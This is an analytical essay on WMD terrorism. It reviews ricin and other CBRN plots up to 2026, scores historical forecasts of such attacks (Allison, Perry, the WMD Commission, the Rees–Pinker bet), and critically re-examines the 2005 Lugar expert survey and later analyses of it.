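Jihadists have also tried to make ricin. In 2003 British police broke up an attempt by Kamel Bourgass, a militant with links to al-Qaeda. Leitenberg dismisses the ricin plots reported in Britain and France in those years as spurious or trivial. In a more serious case in June 2018, police in Cologne raided the flat of a Tunisian supporter of Islamic State, and prosecutors accused him of working on a "biological weapon". Their spokesman said they did not know how, or how widely, he meant to spread the poison, according to an Associated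 Press report reproduced in Hot Air's *Cold War flashback* (2018). A German court convicted him in 2020.

In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who was carrying castor bean mash and whom they linked to Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. He had more scientific education than most people in these cases, but he had not made a weapon. That November, Michail Chkhikvishvili, a leader of the white supremacist Maniac Murder Cult, pleaded guilty in New York to soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for making bombs and ricin. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Leader of White Supremacist Group Pleads Guilty to Soliciting Hate Crimes* (2025) adds that he had planned and solicited a mass-casualty attack on the city. His role was to recruit others and send them instructions, so his case doesn't show that any of them could have made ricin.

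Some would-be attackers switched to a more familiar weapon. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons. A British couple, for example, gave up on ricin in 2016 and turned to explosives. But an Islamic State cell in Sydney switched back. In 2017 it dropped a chemical plan, failed to put a bomb on an airliner, and then returned to chemicals before the authorities stopped it. Still, the cases support the skeptics' claim that terrorists prefer what works. The true number of switches may be higher, because a successful bomber has little reason to mention that he once considered poison.

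### Cases from the autumn of 2026

Several new cases came to light within a few weeks in 2026, and none has yet gone to trial. On September 23, Canadian police arrested a 24-year-old man in Quebec City after an investigation that began in April. He allegedly communicated online with members of Islamic State and took steps toward an attack (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Quebec City man accused of planning a chemical attack*). The same month, authorities in Hastings, Michigan, accused another 24-year-old of making ricin in an apartment. Residents had to leave the building after searchers found traces of the poison (Spidel, 2026, *A 24-year-old man is accused of making ricin inside a Hastings apartment*).

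Then in early October a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a 34-year-old man on charges of possessing ricin. He had already been convicted over a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge near Cleveland. Salley (2026), in *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*, stresses that an indictment is only a charge and not evidence of guilt. If prosecutors prove the charge, he will have turned to a toxin after a bomb plot failed, whereas terrorists who switch weapons usually go from toxins to bombs.

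Hoaxes also continue. MPR News' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026) reports that in November the authorities charged an Oklahoma man over hundreds of letters containing powder sent to public officials. The letters tested so far contained yeast or flour.

Three arrests in a few weeks are weak evidence of an upturn. Local newspapers report such arrests at once, whereas researchers take years to compile a list, so the latest months always look busier relative to the recent past than they really were. It is not clear from the early reports whether chatbots helped any of these men.

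### Access and skill

The Maryland researchers also keep a file on 541 individuals who sought or used CBRN weapons, whatever their motive. Binder concludes that most of them had little skill or experience with chemicals or germs. But of the 148 whose education is on record, 105 had at least some university study, and medicine was the most common field. The press may be more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one, so the true share could be lower. Even so, it is hard to conclude from this group that terrorists failed for lack of education. They lacked practice with the agent itself, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about hands-on skill.

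The deadliest individuals in the file were twelve poisoners who each killed at least five people, 203 in all, or an average of about 17 each. All had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Most of the sophisticated attempts by organised groups killed fewer people than that average. A separate list of 71 purely criminal cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, is far from complete but includes at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. That is more than half as many injuries as the ideological attacks caused in 35 years.

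Many of these criminals used their jobs to get what they needed. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal group in Hawaii released an irritant chemical in nightclubs five times, using its fumigation company to get the chemical. Attackers with access to chemicals of this kind needed little scientific knowledge to hurt people.

Germs are different because a dangerous strain is of little use to someone who cannot work with it. Binder finds that sophisticated biological cases are extremely uncommon and involve only insiders acting as criminals. If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax letters, the US government had trained and supplied the most skilled biological attacker of the period and employed him to protect people from anthrax.

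## Dated predictions and their outcomes

The attacks of these years killed far fewer people than the warnings predicted. Few warnings specified an event, a place and a deadline, so it is harder to judge how badly each one failed. *Terror predictions* (Mueller 2012) collects about seventy quotations, mostly from the decade after September 11. Most concern terrorism in general, such as al-Qaeda cells in American cities. Fewer than twenty mention CBRN weapons, and fewer than half of those include a deadline.

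The table lists the best known of these predictions. One goes back to Allison's *Must We Wait for the Nuclear Morning After?* (1995), a newspaper article published eleven days after the Oklahoma City bombing. The table also includes a famous forecast that Mueller left out, from *World at Risk* (2008), by the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Brier score | Verdict |
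|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, April 1995 | "Every reason to anticipate" nuclear terrorism against American targets, absent a determined programme of action | End of the 1990s | No number given | No attack |
| Walter Laqueur, autumn 1996 | Some terrorist groups "almost certainly will" use WMD | None | No number given | True of crude weapons, not of mass killing |
| Bill Clinton, 1990s, as Richard Clarke recalled in 2000 | 100% chance of a chemical or biological attack in the United States | Ten years | 0 or 1 | True only if the anthrax letters count |
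| John Negroponte, April 2003 | "High probability" that al-Qaeda will attempt a CBRN attack | April 2005 | No number given | Probably false |
| Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorist attack on America more likely than not, "on the current path" | 2014 | Above 0.25 | No attack |
| William Perry, August 2004 | Even chance of a terrorist nuclear strike | 2010 | 0.25 | No attack |
| Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, December 2008 | Terrorist use of a WMD somewhere in the world more likely than not, unless the world acts | End of 2013 | Above 0.25, unless a small attack counts | No large attack |
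| Dick Cheney, February 2009 | "High probability" of an attempt at a catastrophic nuclear or biological attack | "Coming years" | No number given | No known attempt |

Allison in 2004 and Perry, a former US defense secretary, forecast much the same event, so its failure to occur should count as roughly one piece of evidence against them, not two. Perry's forecast was bolder, since an even chance within six years implies an annual hazard of 11.6%, compared with 6.9% for the lowest figure that fits Allison's claim. Perry's odds come from a newspaper column by Nicholas Kristof, who paraphrased them and quoted only Perry's remark about "racing toward unprecedented catastrophe".

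Allison repeated his forecast in 2006, again giving it ten years, which moved the end date later. Mueller complained, in a passage that the Cato Institute reprinted, that the end date was "an ever-receding target". *Just You Wait!* (Shermer, 2016) objects to the same habit in another writer, who had attributed the quiet decade to luck. Shermer says that if the horizon is distant enough, the odds always seem to favour disaster eventually.

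But moving the deadline can be legitimate. If the hazard is 6.9% a year, the chance of an attack in the next ten years is still 50% after two years without one. Allison should have explained why those two years did not change his estimate. Even with the later deadline, his forecast did not fail badly, since at that hazard the chance of no attack from 2004 to 2016 is 44%.

### When the wording decides

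Laqueur, a historian of terrorism, qualified his prediction that some terrorist groups would use weapons of mass destruction by first saying that most were not likely to do so in the foreseeable future. The prediction was safe under a loose definition of such weapons, because Aum Shinrikyo had already released sarin twice when he made it. No group has yet used a weapon that meets the strict definition.

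The most extreme estimate in the table is second-hand. Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told *60 Minutes* in October 2000 that Clinton had put the chance of a chemical or biological attack within ten years at 100%. Clinton had been more careful in public. He began a January 1999 interview with two reporters by saying he wanted to raise awareness without causing "unnecessary panic" (*Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States, 1999).

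Democracy Now!'s *Clinton's Anti-Terrorism Proposal* reported that Clinton's warning described the threat as "highly likely" rather than certain within "the next few years", and that it included a "cybernetic" attack. As Schmid paraphrased the warning, a mere threat within five years would have fulfilled it. That same month, according to a transcript kept by The American Presidency Project, Clarke said the government knew of no imminent attack, but that such attacks were "growing increasingly likely".

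The anthrax letters came less than a year after Clarke's television interview. The prediction came true as Clarke worded it, because the letters were a biological attack in the United States. It probably did not come true as Democracy Now! worded it, because that version specified a terrorist group and the FBI concluded that one man had sent the letters. Neither wording captures what Clinton seems to have feared. The novel that alarmed him was about an engineered virus loose in New York, and the letters killed five people. Clinton would score a perfect 0 on Clarke's wording but a 1, the worst possible score, on what he seems to have meant.

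Negroponte's forecast changed as other people repeated it. In April 2003, as US ambassador to the United Nations, he sent the Security Council a report on al-Qaeda. CBS News quoted the original, in which the US government saw a "high probability" that the group would try to use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon within two years. The version on Mueller's list has "a nuclear or other weapon of mass destruction" instead, which suggests a bomb, although the original wording also covered crude poisons. Rediff pointed out that the American report named no country as the target. Voice of America's *Report Predicts Large Terror Attack Against US in Two Years* (2003) named the United States as the target and presented the forecast as a large attack rather than an attempt to use a weapon.

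Negroponte's forecast probably failed, even though it required only an attempt, and attempts had been made before. Arab News' *Al-Qaeda Can Launch Nuclear, Chemical Attacks, Says CIA* described a CIA paper which noted that groups associated with al-Qaeda had already tried small attacks in Europe with easily made chemicals and toxins. The nearest candidate before April 2005 is the 2004 truck bomb plot in Jordan, but the trucks carried very little pesticide, and Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's network did not formally join al-Qaeda until later that year. An undisclosed plot could still reverse this verdict, but it could not make Voice of America's version of the forecast correct.

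Cheney, who had just left office as vice president, also forecast an attempt, and said its success would depend on whether President Obama kept the Bush administration's policies. That condition made the warning almost impossible to prove wrong, since he could blame Obama if an attack succeeded and credit his own side if it failed. Nearly eighteen years later, no attempt on that scale has come to light.

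### The commission that gave terrorists until 2013

*World at Risk* contains the most official of these forecasts. Congress gave the commission that wrote the report 180 days to assess American efforts against WMD proliferation and terrorism. Former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led the nine-member commission, which included Allison and interviewed more than 250 officials and experts.

The commission forecast in the first sentence of its summary that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one, and left chemical and radiological weapons out of the report because they could not kill as many people. Even odds over those five years imply a hazard rate of nearly 14% a year. That is twice the minimum rate in Allison's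 own 2004 forecast, but the commission's forecast covered biological as well as nuclear attacks, and the whole world rather than only America.

The commissioners did not explain how they arrived at the odds, and much of what they wrote about biological weapons suggests lower odds. They took Aum's failure as a warning against exaggeration, and reported that officials and outside experts believed no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. But they argued that a group could acquire the ability quickly by recruiting skilled scientists, and advised the government to worry more about biologists turning to terrorism than about terrorists learning biology.

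The anthrax letters support this argument. But to conclude that an attack was "more likely than not" by 2013, the commissioners also needed some estimate of how often a skilled scientist joins a terrorist group or becomes an attacker, and they gave none. Instead, they reproduced a government planning scenario, with no likelihood attached, in which a truck sprays anthrax through a crowded city and 13,208 untreated people die.

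The Cato Institute objected to this lack of analysis. Arms Control Wonk's *WMD Terrorism Commission Report* (2008) compared the commission's hundred-odd pages unfavourably with the Gilpatric Report of 1965, a 22-page study of nuclear proliferation that "made an argument". Both criticisms are fair. However, Cato and Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* both quoted the forecast without its opening "unless" clause, which unfairly presented the commissioners' conditional forecast as an unconditional one.

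One of the sharpest critics was a commissioner, Henry Sokolski, who ran a nonproliferation research centre. He signed the report but attached a dissent. In *Additional View of Commissioner Henry Sokolski*, he did not dispute the odds but objected that his colleagues had concentrated on terrorists when the main danger was more states getting nuclear weapons. He wrote that fewer than half the commissioners had received even the single classified briefing on North Korea.

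A month later he told the Arms Control Association's magazine that the forecast depended on a government estimate in which the attack might be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". Graham defended the commission by pointing out that the 2001 letters had killed only five people but cost billions of dollars. That is a good reason to take small attacks seriously, but it also suggests that Graham would have counted a small attack as fulfilling the forecast.

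The commission did not tell readers whether its prediction covered small attacks or only mass killing. If small attacks count, the commission was far too cautious. Binder's list has 28 attempted or completed attacks with biological agents in the 35 years to 2024, and at that average rate the chance of at least one in any five years is about 98%. If only mass killing counts, there had been no case since at least 1990, so odds above 50% needed strong evidence that something had changed.

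The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) returned to the forecast in a report card that January, in which Graham and Talent gave four grounds for it. Terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their way of fighting, al-Qaeda had the reach and organisation to use them, and the materials and technology were spreading. These are grounds for thinking the danger real, but they fit a 5% chance about as well as a 60% one. Graham and Talent also wrote that biological weapons were "well within" al-Qaeda's "present capabilities", and in the next sentence made this depend on recruiting skilled scientists.

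The report card made the forecast easier to score by specifying that Graham and Talent expected an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies", which a single letter was unlikely to do. Unlike Allison, they also kept their original deadline, although almost a quarter of the time had passed. If they still thought the attack more likely than not by the end of 2013, the implied hazard had risen to nearly 18% a year.

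They also graded the government's efforts, praising President Obama's work on nuclear weapons but giving an F for the ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. They saw "no equal sense of urgency" about germs. By their own account, the world was not yet meeting the "unless" condition for the weapon they feared most, which weakens that condition as an excuse for the biological half of the forecast.

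By the end of 2013, nothing like the attack Graham and Talent described had happened. People did mail ricin to Obama that year, which a generous scorer could count as terrorist use of a biological weapon. The forecast the two men spelled out in 2010 was wrong, but a single miss is only weak evidence against odds a little above 50%.

### Lord Rees's million casualties

A bet should avoid these problems, since two people with money at stake have a reason to agree on terms. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400, payable to charity, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees argued that by then thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. He was thinking of lone "weirdos" as well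 as organised terrorists, and of accidents as well as attacks.

COVID-19 killed 1.4 million people in the second half of 2020, by Ridley's count of confirmed deaths, so the dispute was over its cause rather than its size. Rees had won the bet if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and lost if it passed to people from animals. In June 2021 the *New Statesman* asked whether it was time to decide a winner, in a line above Rees's article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021).

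Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, recalls that neither he nor Rees had foreseen an event whose cause was so ambiguous, and that their bet was "too-vague-to-settle" as it stood. In 2022 they adopted a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus, under which Rees would win if at least two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No", so Pinker won under that rule.

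The rule produced a clear result, but one only loosely related to the original question. The eleven agencies included China's, which was never likely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England, which no longer existed. Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he was uncertain but would put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had shifted toward a leak, so both men leaned toward the explanation under which Rees should have won. Ridley shares that view and had friends on both sides of the bet, but his account of the agencies' silence doesn't depend on that view.

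Events since then have not settled the matter. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025) reports that weeks after the deadline, the CIA judged a leak likely, but with "low confidence" and without new intelligence. The CIA's opinion would not have counted in any case, because it isn't a public health agency. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group leaned towards an animal origin. ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025) reports that the group's chair said most scientific data favoured that explanation, but that the group had not received the data it needed to assess a leak.

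Even a clear win for Rees would have given little support to warnings of terrorism, because his bet covered both terror and error, and nobody has shown that terrorists had anything to do with COVID-19. A laboratory leak would show that people with advanced skills and proper facilities can cause a catastrophe by accident, but not how many people can and want to cause one on purpose.

### What a skeptic's list can show

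Mueller, a leading skeptic, chose the quotations in his list of warnings, so they may not be representative. He gives a reference for each but records no outcomes, and some entries are not failures. In February 2010 Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told senators that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had made it a priority to attempt a large attack in the United States within six months. That May a man trained by the Pakistani Taliban left a car bomb in Times Square that failed to explode. Blair's warning was reasonable, although he had named a different organisation.

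In 2005, the journalist Steve Coll asked roughly sixty nuclear weapons scientists and terrorism specialists how many put the chance of a nuclear bomb attack on American soil in the next several decades at under 5%. Three or four raised their hands. That period hasn't ended, so the rest may still turn out to be right. Even if no attack ever comes, an estimate of 10% would not be an obvious mistake.

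The way warnings become famous matters more here than Mueller's politics. Suppose a hundred analysts estimate the chance of an attack within ten years, and their estimates are right on average. Ninety say 1% and ten say 41%, for an average of 5%. A reporter who wants a quotation will call one of the ten, so someone who later collects the quotations will find only people who said 41% and wrongly conclude that the profession was wildly alarmist.

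Surveys are a better guide, because respondents aren't selected for having said something memorable. Mueller's list includes a 2006 survey of 116 foreign policy experts, 79% of whom thought another attack on the scale of September 11 was at least "somewhat likely" in the United States by the end of 2011. No such attack occurred. The question covered attacks with any weapon, so it can't be used to score WMD warnings, but the result suggests that alarm was common among experts, not just among those whom journalists liked to quote. The closest equivalent for nuclear attack is Senator Lugar's survey of 85 experts.

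The list is good evidence for a narrower criticism, that prominent people made confident claims and seldom revisited them. Rudy Giuliani, who was mayor of New York on September 11, is a rare exception. He said in 2005 that any security expert, himself included, would have predicted "dozens and dozens" of similar attacks, and that it "hasn't been quite that bad".

### What the skeptics got wrong

Skeptics made few dated forecasts, so a matching list for them is difficult to draw up. Mueller includes one from December 2004, when the writer Russell Seitz suggested that September 11 might have been so surprising that its own success ruled out a repetition, and that al-Qaeda's "best shot may have been exactly that". Al-Qaeda has not matched it since. But because Seitz wrote "may", a later attack on that scale would not have proved him wrong, just as the absence of an attack does not refute people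 who say that one may come. To get credit for predicting the quiet decades, a skeptic would have had to write down a figure, such as a 1% chance of an attack by 2015.

The worst mistake in the skeptics' definite predictions was about motive. Sprinzak was confident that few terrorists wanted to kill on a huge scale. The September 11 attacks proved him wrong about that, but they did not disprove his doubts about chemical and germ weapons.

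Some skeptics also misjudge which predictions failed. Shermer lists the average answer in Lugar's survey, a 29% chance of a nuclear attack, among "failed predictions" because no attack occurred, but that answer implied a 71% chance of no attack.

Those who warned of WMD terrorism and those who doubted them have both been blamed for overlooking the method used on September 11, but only the first group has been accused of distracting everyone else. Andrew Silke, a terrorism scholar whom Stover quotes, thought that researchers' worst failing before the attacks was missing the importance of al-Qaeda, and that their "obsession" with WMD was probably second. The 9/11 Commission identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, but did not blame a fixation on WMD. Stover himself found that any fixation was limited to rhetoric.

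The warnings certainly affected spending. In a January 1999 briefing preserved by The American Presidency Project, Clarke announced a proposal to spend $2.8 billion the next year on defending against chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The proposal is evidence of diversion only if some of the money or attention would otherwise have gone to stopping hijackers. Silke criticizes what scholars studied, but better scholarship on suicide attacks might not have changed how airlines told their crews to treat hijackers.

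The charge may be stronger for the years that followed. Stover wrote in 2011 that Americans had become more obsessed with WMD terrorism since the attacks. In the same years, terrorists tried to bring down airliners with explosives hidden in a shoe, in underwear and in printer cartridges, and Stover says officials had anticipated none of the three.

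## The 2005 Lugar survey checked against events

In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar sent questionnaires on WMD attacks to 132 specialists, hoping for at least 50 replies, and got 85. He and Senator Sam Nunn had written the 1991 law under which the United States helped secure and destroy Soviet weapons, and he was campaigning for governments to do more. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) gives averages, medians and bar charts of the answers, which makes this the best-documented group forecast of the period.

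The respondents included Allison, Carter, a former CIA director and several former ambassadors. Lugar left out officials then serving in the Bush administration. He printed the respondents' names but did not say who gave which answer.

| Event | Within five years: average (median) | Within ten years: average (median) | Annual hazard implied by the ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack involving a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) | 3.5% |
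| A major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) | 3.9% |
| A major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) | 3.6% |
| A dirty bomb affecting "a major portion of a city" | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) | 5.1% |

The nuclear question covered attacks by states as well as terrorists. In a separate question, 67 of the 85 experts (79%) thought terrorists were more likely to be responsible. Multiplying 29.2% by 79% would be wrong, because 79% is the share of experts who held that view, not the probability that terrorists would be responsible. The survey therefore gives no figure for nuclear terrorism alone. Its 29.2% is close to Bunn's 29%, but the two figures are probabilities of different events.

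"Numerous fatalities" is vague too. A chlorine truck bomb in Iraq that killed dozens of people with its blast rather than the chlorine could arguably count as a chemical attack.

### Who moved the average

The experts disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. One expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 0%, and four put it at 100%. For chemical attacks, 14 experts said 5% or less and 14 said 60% or more.

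In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) re-analysed the survey for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They did not have the individual answers, so they estimated them from the bar charts. The type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the experts, which makes it hard to treat the average as a measurement.

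Answers also clustered at or just above 50%. On the ten-year nuclear question, about 13 of 79 experts gave an answer between 50% and 59%, while only one answered in the forties and one in the sixties. Most of the 13 probably wrote exactly 50%, and some may have meant that they had no idea. If all 13 wrote 50%, they and the four who answered 100%, about a fifth of the panel, contributed 13 of the 29 percentage points in the average, which is the survey's best-known number. The median of 20% is much less sensitive to these answers.

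Very few experts answered 0%, but it is harder to tell how many came close, because Lugar's charts group all answers from just above 0% to 9% in one bar. Lugar does report in the text that 32 of 82 respondents, a sizable minority, put the chance of a nuclear attack within five years at 5% or less.

Lugar wrote that the risk of an attack was "real and increasing over time". The survey's averages support "real" better than "increasing". For a nuclear attack, the five-year average implies a hazard of 3.6% a year and the ten-year average 3.5%. The total probability is higher over ten years because the period is longer.

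Booker and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that the experts' ten-year estimates were too low given their five-year ones. But averaging can make the ten-year figure look too low even when every expert is consistent. Suppose one expert sees no risk and another sees a 50% chance in every five-year period. Their five-year estimates average 25%. Their ten-year estimates should be 0% and 75%, which average 37.5%, but a 25% chance in each of two five-year periods would give 44%.

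### Where the 70% came from

The survey's most alarming figures are for an attack of any of the four kinds. Lugar put the combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. He had never asked anyone for a combined figure. He had also just warned that nobody could calculate one by compounding the separate answers, because the risks are not independent. Yet compounding the medians gives almost exactly what he printed:

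Five years: 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 0.48

Ten years: 1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 0.67

Even the small shortfall in the second line may come from a chemical median that is too low. Lugar gives it as 15% for both periods, which is odd. As Booker and colleagues read his chart, only 35 of 80 experts gave a ten-year answer below 20%, so the ten-year median should be at least 20%. Using 20% raises the result to 0.69.

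Booker and colleagues write that no combination of the averages or medians produces 50% and 70%, and they suggest that Lugar's staff may have added the bar charts together. Compounding the medians and rounding up seems a simpler explanation, though Lugar never said what he did. (Compounding the averages gives 61% and 80%.)

His warning about independence was sound. The 70% also should not be treated as the experts' own estimate, because compounding their average answers ignores how their opinions were distributed. Suppose half of a panel sees no risk and the other half gives each of the four attacks a 40% chance. The average for each attack is 20%, and compounding four of those gives 59%. But even if the pessimists regard the attacks as independent, they would put the combined risk at 87% and the rest would put it at zero, so the panel's true average is 44%.

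### Scoring a decade without an attack

According to Booker and colleagues, none of the four kinds of attack has happened since 2005. Subtracting the panel's average estimate for each kind from 100% gives the probability it assigned to no such attack, which shows how surprised the panel should have been.

Booker and colleagues treated each average as the expected number of attacks, m, and used the Poisson formula exp(−m) for the chance of none. This slightly overstates the chance of a decade without an attack, because a 29.2% chance of at least one attack corresponds to 0.345 expected attacks rather than 0.292. Two of their printed results are also wrong by their own method.

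| Type of attack, ten years | Chance of none, from the average | Chance of none, Poisson method | Figure that Booker and colleagues print | Brier score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 71% | 75% | 75% | 0.09 |
| Biological | 67% | 72% | 72% | 0.11 |
| Chemical | 70% | 74% | 82% | 0.09 |
| Radiological | 60% | 67% | 82% | 0.16 |

The chemical figure should be exp(−0.305) = 0.74 and the radiological figure exp(−0.398) = 0.67. Both errors make the experts look more accurate than they were, because they overstate the probability of a decade without an attack that their estimates implied.

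Another of their conclusions is too harsh. They treat the five-year averages as rates, calculate chances of no attack of around 50%, and conclude that this method is "no better than flipping a coin". But those calculations cover fifteen years, or three five-year periods. Over the five years that Lugar asked about, the same method gives chances of no attack between 76% and 85%. Over thirty years, the chemical rate would give 30%. The results are close to 50% because the calculations cover fifteen years, so they don't measure the experts' skill.

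They also label 0% the "correct" answer, although a forecast of 5% is compatible with nothing happening. It is more useful to calculate, for each possible five-year answer, the chance of four periods in a row without an attack, which covers the two decades to 2025. That chance is 81% for an answer of 5%, 52% for 15%, 32% for 25% and 4% for 55%.

Booker and colleagues infer from this that good forecasters would nearly all have answered below 10%. That threshold is too strict, because an answer of 15% still implies a slightly better than even chance of two decades without an attack. The calculation is strong evidence only against people who answered 50% or more, as nine experts did for a nuclear attack, and even then it assumes that they would have given the same answer again in 2010, 2015 and 2020.

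Booker and colleagues also show how much the years without an attack should change the panel's estimate. They fit a smooth curve to the spread of answers, treat it as the state of opinion in 2005, and use Bayes' theorem to update it on the absence of an attack. In effect, this weights each expert's answer by the probability he gave to no attack occurring. The four experts who were certain of a nuclear attack get zero weight, and one who said 50% gets half the weight of one who said 0%.

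The average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years falls from 29.2% to 23.2%, and the five-year average falls from 16.4% to 12.8%. These figures are consistent with updating on a single period without an attack in each case. A second decade without an attack would lower the ten-year average to about 19%.

They offer this only as an illustration and doubt that the survey is good enough to serve as a starting point. The curve also describes how much the experts disagreed with one another, which may differ greatly from how uncertain a well-informed person should have been. If most of the panel shared the same mistake, reweighting its members would correct little of it.

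Each average implied that the attack in question would probably not happen within the decade, and each has a better Brier score than a forecast of 50%. The forecasts look worse when combined. If the four risks were independent, the averages left only a 20% chance that none of the attacks would happen. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the chance was 60%. A skeptic who gave each attack a 1% chance would have put the chance of no attacks at 96% or more. The outcome therefore favours the skeptic by about five to one if the risks were independent, and by less than two to one if they overlapped as much as possible.

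Individual experts scored worse, on average, than their average forecasts suggest, because the Brier score squares each error and so gives large errors more weight. If two people forecast 0% and 60% for an event that doesn't happen, their average forecast of 30% scores 0.09, but their own scores are 0 and 0.36, which average 0.18.

### A clearer miss on new nuclear states

Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. This forecast is easier to check because each expert gave a number that can be too high or too low. The right answer for the ten years to 2015 is one or none, depending on whether North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, already had a working weapon when the experts replied. Sixty of the 77 who answered expected between two and five new nuclear states and nine expected more, so at least 69 of the forecasts (about 90%) were too high.

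The panel did no better over twenty years. The median forecast was six new nuclear states, and only three of 63 experts expected fewer than two. The five-year forecasts were mostly right if North Korea counts as a new nuclear state, since 65 of 83 experts had said one or two.

These errors show that the panel leaned toward pessimism about governments building nuclear weapons, and they are better evidence of that pessimism than the absence of a rare event could be. They do not show that the forecasts of terrorism were wrong, because a government's decision to build a bomb is a different matter from a terrorist plot.

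The choice of experts probably contributed. Lugar and his staff picked people they knew, and a former aide described the exercise to Booker and colleagues as a "hearing" of "elites". No respondent thought their country was spending too much on non-proliferation. Nearly all answered nearly every question, though few can have been experts on all of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

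Michael Krepon, who had taken part in the survey, looked back on it in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). He explained the pessimism by citing the political scientist Richard Betts's remark that the people interested in the question are "those inclined to be worried about it". Krepon also thought that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to be valid. He was mistaken about that, because a panel that puts the risk of a nuclear attack at 16% thinks an attack is unlikely.

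### How the caveats got lost

Lugar wrote that his study was "not meant to be a scientific poll" of the national security community. In the appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collected 119 documents that cited the survey up to mid-2023. They class 14 as critical. Another 15 raised doubts about the survey but used its numbers anyway. The remaining 90 raised no doubts, though some of these only listed the survey in a footnote. Of the 94 documents that repeated specific results, 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

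Many writers also misreported the forecast. A 2007 Congressional Research Service report said experts saw a 25% chance of a dirty bomb attack "in the United States" by 2010, but Lugar's question did not specify a country. A nursing thesis also gave the United States as the location of the nuclear attack. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, reported a 70% chance of "a nuclear terrorist act", but that figure covered all four kinds of weapon. A handbook for parliamentarians said "a median of 20 per cent agreed" on the probability of a nuclear attack, but 20% was the median estimate of the risk, not the share of respondents who agreed.

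Critics of the survey made similar mistakes. One wrote in 2016 that it had predicted as many as seven new nuclear states by that year, but seven was roughly the average forecast for twenty years, and the average for ten years was four. In 2015 Krepon called the experts' forecasts "badly wrong", and Shermer later similarly listed the 29% among failed predictions.

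## Did prevention keep the attack from happening?

Senator Lugar was campaigning for programmes to prevent WMD attacks when he surveyed experts on how likely such attacks were. If those programmes worked, the absence of an attack in the years after 2005 does not count against the experts who expected one. Allison examined this possibility in "Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?" (PRISM, *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2018).

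Allison claimed in his 2004 book that nuclear terrorism was both inevitable and preventable, and critics objected that it could not be both. He answered, with an argument borrowed from the investor Warren Buffett, that an attack is close to inevitable only if the annual risk stays high. If the chance of an attack is 10% every year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 99.5%. If governments cut the annual chance to 1%, the 50-year chance falls to 39.5%.

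### The case that governments changed the odds

By Allison's count, the Soviet Union left 22,000 short-range nuclear weapons in 14 of its 15 successor states, and 3,200 long-range ones in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then US defense secretary, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their stockpile, as many as 250 weapons could go astray. Under the law that Lugar and Nunn had written, the United States helped return the short-range weapons to Russia and eliminate the long-range ones in those three states. Twenty-five years later, nobody had found a loose weapon. The Nunn-Lugar program was not the only reason, because the Russian army had its own reasons to hold on to its warheads.

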